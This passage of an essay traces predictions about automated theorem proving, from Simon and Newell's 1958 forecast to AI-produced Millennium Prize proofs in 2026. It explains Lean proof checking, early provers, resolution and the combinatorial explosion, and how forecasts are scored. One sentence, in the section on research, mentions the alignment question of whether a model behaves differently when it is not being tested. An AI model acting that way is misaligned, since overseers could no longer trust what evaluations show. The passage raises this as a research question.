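# How past predictions about automated theorem proving bear on forecasts of automated research

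## Theorem provers, automated research and how forecasts are scored

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when machines would prove theorems that mathematicians care about. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and some predicted results arrived early, so we can compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison matters outside mathematics because people now make the same kind of prediction about research in general, and about artificial intelligence (AI) research in particular.

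Past forecasts have missed widely in both directions. In the lecture *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the AI pioneers Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an important new theorem within ten years. Even on a generous count, it took almost forty. By contrast, in August and September 2025, the median expert in *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with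 the company's model Claude, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

It is hard to tell how wrong the 2025 experts were, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. Judging their forecasts requires understanding what a machine proof is, what else research involves, and how forecasts are scored.

### Formal proofs and proof checkers

An ordinary proof is written for other mathematicians, who fill in the steps that the author leaves out. A formal proof includes every step, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice the checking takes a computer. The very small example below, written in Lean, the formal language most popular among mathematicians, proves that the sum of two even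 numbers is even.

```
theorem even_plus_even (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state that if *a* is twice some whole number *m*, and *b* is twice some whole number *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice the sum *m* + *n*. The last line proves this by replacing *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n*, then applying the distributive law, which Lean's library calls `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides of the equation are then 2*m* + 2*n*, which completes the proof. If the third line ended in `2 * (m + n) + 1`, the two sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

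Lean is primarily a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Many people call it a "theorem prover", but that term is better kept for programs that search for proofs. A small component called the kernel does the checking, and nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it. New proofs can cite any theorem in Mathlib, a shared library that has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales.

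Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, while someone looking for a proof has to choose each step, usually from many options that are nearly all useless. Simon drew this contrast in 1957, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces. He said that "a simple algorithm could be devised" for verifying proofs, but that discovering them called for something creative. Recent cases support this. According to Quanta Magazine, some 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, at a computing cost that an OpenAI researcher put at several million dollars. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, yet a log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that one independent checker verified all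 of it in under 28 minutes.

A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Lean cannot determine whether that statement is the one people had in mind, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says explicitly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example in which three lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement is a valid statement, and only an attempted proof of it would fail. Mismatches also occur in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's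 main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

The checker could also contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers after AI models became good at finding them. The remedy is to run several checkers written by different people, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. For the Riemann proof, volunteers put the statement in a separate file, used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several checkers (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. This gives about as much certainty as mathematics offers, and few other fields can check their results in a comparable way.

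### What counts as a machine proof

The phrase "computer proof" covers several activities, and a forecast about one of them may say little about the others.

An automatic theorem prover takes a statement and "will find a proof or fail" (van Doorn, 2024, *The internals of Lean*). In the classic programs, people wrote both the rules of inference and the heuristics, which are rules for choosing which steps to try first and don't guarantee success. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, describes a well-known case from 1996, in which a program called EQP ran for eight days on the Robbins conjecture, then an open question in algebra, and produced a fifteen-line proof.

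Computer-assisted case checking is much less ambitious. Mathematicians reduce a theorem to a long but finite list of cases, and a program checks each one. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map in the plane, used this method and had 1,476 cases by Beeson's count. Beeson holds that the proof did not fulfil the 1958 prediction, and this seems right, because people had found the argument and the computer did the calculations.

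Language models write proofs in English or directly in Lean. In English they can make the same mistakes as people. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have already been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. When a model writes in Lean, the checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. Even then, the argument may have come from people. Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, writing 13 million lines in 11 days. Hales compares this with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, which took people about 20 work-years. The saving of labour is remarkable, but mathematicians had known since the 1990s that Fermat's theorem was true. A forecast about "AI proving theorems" should specify whether translating a known proof into a formal one would count.

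### What research involves besides proof

Even in pure mathematics, proving is one part of the work. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* also counts new concepts, open conjectures, algorithms, methods and the exposure of a flaw in an accepted proof as discoveries. His example is Galois, whose result about polynomial equations mattered less in the long run than the concept of a group, which he introduced along the way. The work behind the Navier–Stokes proof was similarly divided. The Clay Institute set the question in 2000, and Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked out an unusual strategy for attacking it, on which OpenAI's effort relied heavily. The agents supplied the hard step that was still missing.

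In experimental sciences, researchers also have to choose a question worth asking, design and run an experiment that bears on it, and judge whether the result means what it appears to mean. Research on AI is mostly experimental. Its experiments consist largely of training or altering a model and measuring what it then does, which takes computing time however quickly researchers come up with ideas. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able. For example, a researcher might change the training procedure and test whether the new model completes more programming tasks. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A researcher might ask whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when nothing suggests a test, and a good part of the problem is deciding what evidence would settle that.

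Simon and Newell called a problem ill-structured if its variables were verbal or symbolic, if its goal was vague, or if no workable algorithm for it existed. Proving a stated theorem was ill-structured in 1957 because nobody had a workable algorithm, but the goal was clear, and a checker can now confirm success mechanically. A research goal such as "find out something important about how to train models" is vague and has no such check. Any inference from theorem proving to research has to account for this difference, which is larger for some kinds of research than for others.

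AI can assist researchers or replace them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI as an assistant to verify his own papers in Lean, while a person still decides what to work on. AI that replaced researchers would carry out the whole cycle, from choosing the question to judging the answer. The usual measure of progress from assistance to replacement is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster research advances with AI than without it. If AI instantly does the tasks that used to take half of researchers' time, research goes twice as fast, and it can't go any faster until AI takes over some of the remaining work. A forecast of a large speed-up therefore assumes that AI will take over even the parts of the job it does worst.

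### How forecasters keep score

A forecast that anyone can check needs resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. These can be detailed, as in LEAP's Millennium Prize question. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute declares it solved. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Whether AI "substantially assisted" depends on what five specialists would agree about its contribution.

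Forecasts about timing usually give either the probability that an event happens by a stated date or a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A full forecast contains both. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their combined forecast had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030 and a 7.3% probability of a date after January 2070. Quoting only "2035" would make the forecasters sound much surer than they were, and would make their forecast look more wrong than it was if a proof came early.

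To score a probability, forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the true chance of the event is *q*. The average score for announcing *p* is then

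*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So a forecaster who wants a good score does best to report an honest probability, with no exaggeration for effect and no retreat to the middle.

The score on a single forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and checking this takes many reasonably independent forecasts. If a hundred experts all gave low odds to the same proof and it then appeared, that would be closer to one piece of evidence about expert forecasts than to a hundred.

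The wording of a forecast can matter as much as its probability. In an invented example, a forecaster in January 2025 gives a 20% chance that AI will prove a certain conjecture by the end of 2026. In October 2026 a language model writes a proof using a strategy that a mathematician suggested, and Lean accepts it. The journal's referees don't finish reviewing the proof until 2028.

| Resolution criteria | Result at the end of 2026 | Brier score |
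|---|---|---|
| A public proof written by an AI system passes a proof checker | Yes | 0.64 |
| An AI system proves the conjecture with no human help on strategy | No | 0.04 |
| A peer-reviewed journal has published an AI system's proof | No | 0.04 |

The forecaster's belief and the events that followed are the same in every row, but the forecast looks poor with the first wording and shrewd with the other two.

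The same thing happens with real questions. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a generalist with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments), told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had put only 2% on the Millennium Prize question for 2027 because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, a detail he expected to help his Brier score. It will help, because a proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. We will therefore learn almost nothing from his near-perfect score for 2027 about how well he foresaw the mathematics, and his 40% forecast for 2030 is a better test of that.

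Older predictions often came with no criteria, so later readers had to supply their own. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem. Beeson considers this fulfilled on 10 December 1996, when EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Some years later, Colton concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. EQP had proved the conjecture, but Robbins had proposed it.

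## 1956 to 1969, the first provers and the ten-year prediction

Simon and Newell based their ten-year prediction on very few working programs, the most important of which was their own. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had built the Logic Theorist, one of the first theorem provers. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* dates its first description to a 15 June 1956 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The program's problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The book's opening chapters cover propositional logic, the logic of statements built with "not", "and", "or" and "implies".

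### How the Logic Theorist worked

The Logic Theorist started from the statement it had to prove and looked for something that would imply it. It had three main moves.

1. **Substitution.** The program compared the goal with the axioms and with the theorems already in its memory. If replacing the variables in one of them produced the goal, the proof was finished.
2. **Detachment.** It looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the goal. A then became a new goal, or subgoal, because a proof of A would complete the proof.
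3. **Chaining.** If the goal was "A implies C" and the program found a known statement "A implies B", it took "B implies C" as a subgoal. It could also chain from the other end.

The program put its subgoals on a list and applied the same moves to each until one matched a known theorem or the program ran out of time or memory.

Theorem 2.45 of *Principia*, for example, states that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P". An earlier theorem states that "A implies B" implies "not B implies not A". If A is replaced with P and B with "P or Q", the second half of that earlier theorem becomes the goal. Detachment therefore gives the subgoal "P implies (P or Q)", which can be proved by substitution because it is an instance of another earlier theorem.

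At each step of a proof, many earlier theorems could apply, but most of them did not lead to a proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore gave their program heuristics, such as first trying the theorems that resembled the goal.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and stopped after 23 minutes without proving theorem 2.31. Most of its 14 failures came from a lack of time or memory. It found a more elegant proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's. Colton relates that its makers submitted an article about the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, and that the journal refused it for that reason. Russell wrote to Simon in November 1956 that he was willing to believe "everything in deductive logic can be done by machinery".

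The program failed to prove more than a quarter of the theorems it tried, and these were elementary exercises in logic. History of Information therefore overstates the program's ability by crediting it with proving theorems as well as a talented mathematician.

### Wang's exhaustive procedure

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer, which he described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The one for propositional logic never had to guess. It wrote each problem as a line with an arrow in the middle, and a line counts as true if something on its left is false or something on its right is true. The program found the leftmost connective ("not", "or" and so on) and removed it by a fixed rule. Removing a "not" moves its statement across the arrow. Removing an "or" on the right leaves its two halves side by side. For theorem 2.45 the whole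 proof is:

```
not (P or Q)  →  not P
              →  not P, (P or Q)
           P  →  P or Q
           P  →  P, Q            valid
```

The last line is valid because P appears on both sides of the arrow. Some rules split a line into two, and then both must end in a valid line. If the two sides of a final line share no letter, that line gives a counterexample, so the program either proves a statement or refutes it. Every step removes a connective, so the process always stops.

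| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 |
| First 52 theorems | 38 proved | All proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters in about 37 minutes. It spent nearly all of that time reading in the problems and printing the results, and less than 3 minutes proving the theorems. Another of the programs dealt with predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". It proved about 85% of the 150 or so theorems in the next five chapters in about an hour, and Wang later extended his results to all of the nearly 400 theorems of pure logic in the book. By July 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, a program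 of his could prove 376 theorems in nine minutes, after he had spent seven hours typing them up in code.

These results overturned the expectation that exhaustive methods would be too slow. Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued that an automatic procedure would need something like thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. In *The new uses of the abstract* (*Fortune*, June 1958), the science writer George Boehm wrote that a methodical program "might take years for the fastest computer to carry out". Wang wrote his programs that same summer, and his method proved theorem 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second of computing. He wrote that his rivals had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". The IBM 704 was a better machine than JOHNNIAC, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The pessimistic estimates were about a particularly bad algorithm, and people had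 read them as estimates about the problem.

Newell, Shaw and Simon could fairly have replied that they were studying how people solve problems when no efficient procedure exists, as is the case in most of mathematics. Wang accepted part of this. In full predicate logic, his method sometimes has to use the same formula repeatedly, and it may run forever if the statement is not a theorem. He was surprised to find that every theorem of predicate logic in *Principia* belonged to a simple class for which the method always finishes. *Principia* was therefore an unusually easy test for a machine, and success on it by either method was poor evidence of how machines would do in number theory or geometry.

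Wang's remaining program is less well known, but it bears more directly on the word "discover" in the prediction. It built its own propositions from basic symbols and kept the true ones that its rules did not class as trivial. In one hour it formed and tested about 14,000 propositions and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because the rules were too crude and let through too many theorems of no interest.

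### Gelernter's diagrams

At IBM, Herbert Gelernter built a program for school geometry, which he presented in 1959. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from the goal, but it also used a diagram, represented as coordinates for the points in the figure.

One way to prove that two line segments are equal is to find two congruent triangles that contain them, and a figure with several lines may offer many pairs to try. Gelernter's program first used the coordinates to check whether a pair was congruent in the drawing. If it was not, the subgoal was false and the program dropped it. If it was, the program still had to prove the congruence, because it might be an accident of the drawing.

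Unlike most heuristics, checking statements against a drawing carried no risk of discarding the right path, provided that the drawing fitted the conditions of the theorem. By 1960 Gelernter's group had more than fifty proofs on file, and they doubted that any but the brightest high-school students could have solved the hardest problems with the same stock of theorems. However, the method depends on a quick way to spot false statements. A drawing provides one in plane geometry, but many other areas of mathematics have nothing as convenient.

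### The prediction and its reasons

According to Simon and Newell, Simon delivered the lecture at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the ten-year deadline was November 1967. Beeson believes that Simon first made the prediction in 1956, which would move the deadline to 1966. Extracts in Conversable Economist give four predictions for the decade. A computer would be the world's chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

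In the lecture, Simon based these dates on existing programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The dates also rested on a theoretical claim by Simon and Newell, who thought they had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems by heuristics, and that a large, fast computer could therefore be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. Simon warned the audience that successful examples "are still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell two written letters apart, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", one that designed small electric motors, and one that composed music in the style of Palestrina.

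The weak point is the step from these programs to an important theorem. The published extracts contain no estimate of how much harder such a theorem would be to prove than an exercise from *Principia*, or of how fast the search space grows as proofs get longer. That growth became the standard objection from the mid-1960s. The main example, the Logic Theorist, was also weaker than it looked. Simon had presented it as doing the "creative" and "intuitive" work of a scientist, but within a year Wang had done the same work better with a fixed routine.

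Many people at the time did not believe the prediction. Boehm reported that "most mathematicians scoff at the idea". Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, sent a sarcastic letter to the journal that had printed the lecture. Bellman (1958) wrote in *Letter to the Editor* that would-be prophets should follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, where they summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer each one.

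Wang was as close to the technology as Simon and Newell were, and had better results. He thought machines might prove difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future", but gave no date, so his prediction can't be scored as right or wrong. As an easier first step, he suggested using machines to formalise existing proofs. He also expected the work to lead to mechanical checks of new results, much like debugging a program, which describes what Lean does now. In his 1960 lectures, The Harvard Crimson reported, he called the results so far "slight" but "better than I expected". He also repeated the computer scientist E. F. Moore's comparison of work on thinking machines to alchemy, which never found the philosopher's stone but was sometimes useful to chemistry.

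### The outcome in 1967

By the deadline, the best candidate came from SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics), an interactive program that a person guided through a proof. According to a footnote by Beeson, a user steering SAM towards a proof of a known theorem in 1966 noticed that an equation the program had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question. The question was in lattice theory, which studies ordered sets where any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The result became known as SAM's lemma, and an account of it appeared in 1969. Historians of the field widely regard it as the first new mathematical result found with help from an automated theorem prover.

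If Beeson's date is right, SAM's lemma came about a year before the deadline. The lemma was new and a machine had derived it, but a person had to recognise that the equation mattered, because the program had no means of doing so. The lemma also answered a specialised question that few mathematicians outside lattice theory would have called important.

The table compares the candidates mentioned so far with the prediction's four conditions. The last row is the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture.

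| Candidate | Did the program find the statement? | Did it find the proof? | Was the theorem new? | Was it important? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, theorem 2.85 (1956) | No | Yes | No, only the proof | No |
| Wang's generated theorems (1958) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but mostly trivial | No |
| SAM's lemma (1966) | Yes, but a person saw its use | Yes, with guidance | Yes | To specialists |
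| EQP, Robbins conjecture (1996) | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

None of the first three has a plain "yes" in every column, so the prediction failed at its deadline. It was partly right, because a machine had contributed something new to mathematics within the decade.

Whether the prediction has since come true depends on how people read it, and the two later verdicts start from slightly different wordings. Beeson, who counts the Robbins proof as fulfilling the prediction, paraphrases the prediction as computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which omits "discover" and "important". Colton, who does not count the proof, keeps those two words but drops "new". Boehm's 1958 article supports the stricter reading, reporting that Newell and Simon expected a theorem "that never occurred to any human mathematician". If Boehm understood them correctly, Colton has the better case, because Robbins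 had already thought of the Robbins conjecture.

Simon told Colton that the prediction had not come true because researchers had largely abandoned heuristics for complete methods, which are sure to find a proof eventually but struggle with hard results. Colton thought this a little unfair, since some provers did use heuristics, and added that few pure mathematicians had taken any interest in the programs. He thought the main problem was the assumption that a computer would work alone, finding an important conjecture and then proving it. Researchers had put far more effort into proving statements than into proposing them. Wang's thousand dull theorems had already shown that proposing interesting statements was a separate problem from proving them.

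In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. By then Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture. Simon's judgement is defensible as to what computers would be able to do, but "within ten years" was badly wrong for both chess and mathematics.

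### Were the early optimists typical?

People often cite the 1957 lecture as proof that AI experts are always too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this idea for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by reading histories of the field and tracing many old forecasts to their original sources. He studied forecasts of human-level AI, a far larger goal than proving one theorem, but many of the same people made both kinds of forecast.

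He found real optimism, strongest between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970, Good had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

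Some of the most quoted forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of work, including some problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article is full of other errors.

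Cautious researchers left fewer written predictions. Muehlhauser observes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention how fast the field would advance, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. Opinion varied. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, recalled in 1961 that Moore had drawn a chart of computer scientists, running from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought they were already close to thinking. Moore put Shannon slightly on the believers' side of the middle. Shannon said that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success", but he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the following ten or twenty years.

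The earliest known survey dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. A survey in 1957 might have produced more optimistic answers, because some early hopes had failed by 1972. Still, only about a quarter of these specialists expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, the view that people now attribute to the whole field.

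In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' answers resembled those of non-experts and of earlier forecasters who had already been proved wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date for human-level AI, whoever gives it. The database is less useful for judging the early experts as a group. Muehlhauser counted 65 forecasts in a later version, and only five were by AI scientists from before 1971. Another 41 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s and from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

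The early optimists were probably not typical. They were a few prominent people, several of whom had just built something that worked, and they were unusually willing to say when they expected further success. The 1957 prediction is good evidence that builders can extrapolate too far from a first success, but poor evidence of what experts in general believed. If Boehm described them accurately, most mathematicians did not expect such progress, and they were right about that decade.

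## 1965 to 1985, the argument from combinatorial explosion

By the mid-1960s, sceptics had a specific objection to predictions like Simon's, the combinatorial explosion. A prover has several possible steps at each point, so the number of sequences it could try grows exponentially as proofs get longer. This problem affected even resolution, the most promising general method of the time.

### Resolution

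The logician Alan Robinson published the resolution rule in 1965. According to *The Birth of Prolog* (Bembenek, 2016), Robinson thought that earlier provers ran into avoidable combinatorial trouble because their simple inference rules did not suit machines. Resolution took larger steps and was the only inference rule a prover needed.

Resolution proves a statement by showing that its denial leads to a contradiction. The program writes the axioms and the denial as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". If one clause contains A and another contains "not A", the program can merge them and drop those two parts. From "A or B" and "not A or C" it gets "B or C", which must hold whether A is true or false. If the clauses contain variables, the program first fills them in so that the two parts match. The proof is complete when the program derives the empty clause, which has no alternatives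 and so cannot be true.

The example below proves that 12² is even.

```
1.  not Four(x) or Even(x)      every multiple of 4 is even
2.  not Even(y) or Even(y²)     the square of an even number is even
3.  Four(12)                    12 is a multiple of 4
4.  not Even(12²)               the denial of the claim
5.  Even(12)                    from 1 and 3, with x = 12
6.  not Even(12)                from 2 and 4, with y = 12
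7.  (empty clause)              from 5 and 6
```

The proof takes three steps, but a program that tries every combination takes more. It can combine lines 1 to 4 in five ways, and only two of them give lines 5 and 6. One of the others combines line 2 with a copy of itself, giving "if *y* is even, so is *y*⁴". That is true but useless here, and it leads to *y*⁸, *y*¹⁶ and so on forever. In the second round the program can make twelve more combinations, which produce eight different clauses, one of which is the contradiction.

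Clauses multiply because each new one can potentially be combined with any of the others. If every pair produced one new clause, ten clauses would become 55 after one round, 1,495 after two and more than 1.1 million after three. Real growth is slower, since most pairs can't be combined and a good program deletes duplicates. Resolution is complete, so a systematic program will eventually find a contradiction if the statement follows from the axioms, but this may take a very long time.

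### The arithmetic of branching

If a prover has *b* choices at each step (its branching factor), there are *b*ᵈ possible sequences of *d* steps. With 10 choices per step, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ sequences. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a billion sequences per second, a rate far beyond any computer of the 1970s, and how that time changes under different assumptions.

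| Situation | Sequences to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 choices, 20 steps | 10²⁰ | About 3,200 years |
| Five more steps | 10²⁵ | About 317 million years |
| 20 steps, computer 1,000 times faster | 10²⁰ | About 3 years |
| 20 steps, only 2 choices worth trying at each | About 1 million | About a thousandth of a second |
| 20 steps, halfway point known in advance | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20 seconds |

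With ten options at each step, adding five steps to a proof multiplies the work by 100,000. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time, and if speeds double every two years, that gain takes nearly seven years. Good choices about what to search help far more than speed. In the fourth row, a heuristic rules out eight of the ten options at each step without ever discarding the right one. In the last row, somebody has guessed a statement that the proof reaches halfway through, so the program can run two separate ten-step searches.

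Shortening the proof also helps. Stickel (1985), in *Automated Deduction By Theory Resolution*, built knowledge of a subject into the resolution step itself, so the program no longer had to reason from that subject's axioms one at a time. In the example above, a program with a built-in procedure for even numbers could find the contradiction between lines 3 and 4 in one step instead of three.

None of these improvements removes the exponential. With only two choices per step, a 100-step proof still lies among about 10³⁰ sequences.

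### The case for pessimism

Two critics turned this growth into an argument about the future of the field. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made his case in Dreyfus (1965), *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, where the Logic Theorist had begun. The other was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, whom Britain's Science Research Council asked for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey, with replies from people who knew the field better, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. The survey badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

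Neither critic set the argument out formally, but their texts contain these premises:

1. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the search. Dreyfus thought this came inevitably with any maze of choices.
2. Faster computers cannot keep up. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out" the gains from computer power.
3. Only heuristics reduce the search enough, and they work only when programmers put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular subject.
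4. Programs cannot acquire that knowledge for themselves.

The conclusion is that general-purpose programs will not solve hard problems, in mathematics or elsewhere.

Lighthill defended the fourth premise from experience. Learning had worked only on very small tasks, such as recognising the ten spoken digits, and chess programs relied on rules that people had written for judging positions. Dreyfus defended it with a theory, citing a chess player who was recorded thinking aloud. The player began by noticing an undefended rook and only afterwards worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by going through everything on the board. Dreyfus concluded that zeroing in was a different kind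 of information processing, and that digital computers could not do it.

He applied this to mathematics as well. He expected computers to do well where a mechanical procedure can settle every question, as Wang's program had. In the rest of mathematics, he thought, proofs took both intuition and calculation, and a computer could supply only the calculation. Major progress there, he wrote, "must await computers of an entirely different sort". He thought people who believed digital computers were still far from their limits were close to deluding themselves.

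Dreyfus also collected predictions that had already failed. In 1960 Gelernter had written that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine had done so by 1965. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Ashby said the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had published it in about AD 300.

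Lighthill's forecast was narrower than his reputation suggests. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect the 20th century to produce a highly general program that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. He refused to speculate beyond 2000. Some respected scientists had written to him with much bolder forecasts, including an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

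### Replies from McCarthy and Bledsoe

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had treated the combinatorial explosion as a discovery, when researchers had known about it from the beginning. He added that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing the explosion. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about what general-purpose heuristics could do for theorem provers.

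McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misunderstood where the difficulty lay. Lighthill was disappointed that people had to put detailed knowledge into their programs. McCarthy answered that nobody yet knew how to represent much of that knowledge in a computer, and that most AI researchers expected to need progress on this before programs could acquire knowledge for themselves. He cited chess, where experiments had shown that programs usually went wrong because they had never looked at the right line of play. Early programmers had assumed, as Lighthill still did, that the important heuristics were in the rules for judging a position. The chess result fits the arithmetic above, where choosing what to examine matters more than speed.

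McCarthy's reply weakens the charge that researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion, but it does not weaken the third and fourth premises. Researchers had known about the problem for fifteen years, but that is little evidence that they were close to a solution.

Woody Bledsoe, a mathematician at the University of Texas, had worked on resolution and came to think that provers should use the methods of mathematicians. In 1972, he, Robert Boyer and William Henneman published a program that proved limit theorems from elementary calculus, including the theorem that every differentiable function is continuous.

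A simple limit theorem shows how the program worked. Suppose that *f*(*x*) approaches *L* and *g*(*x*) approaches *M*, and the goal is to prove that *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) approaches *L* + *M*. The program has to show that the difference between the two sums becomes smaller than any positive number ε. The axioms of arithmetic allow an enormous number of ways to rewrite that difference, and a plain resolution prover could wander among them indefinitely. Bledsoe's "limit heuristic" made the program look inside the difference for quantities that it already knew to be small. The difference then becomes

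(*f*(*x*) − *L*) + (*g*(*x*) − *M*),

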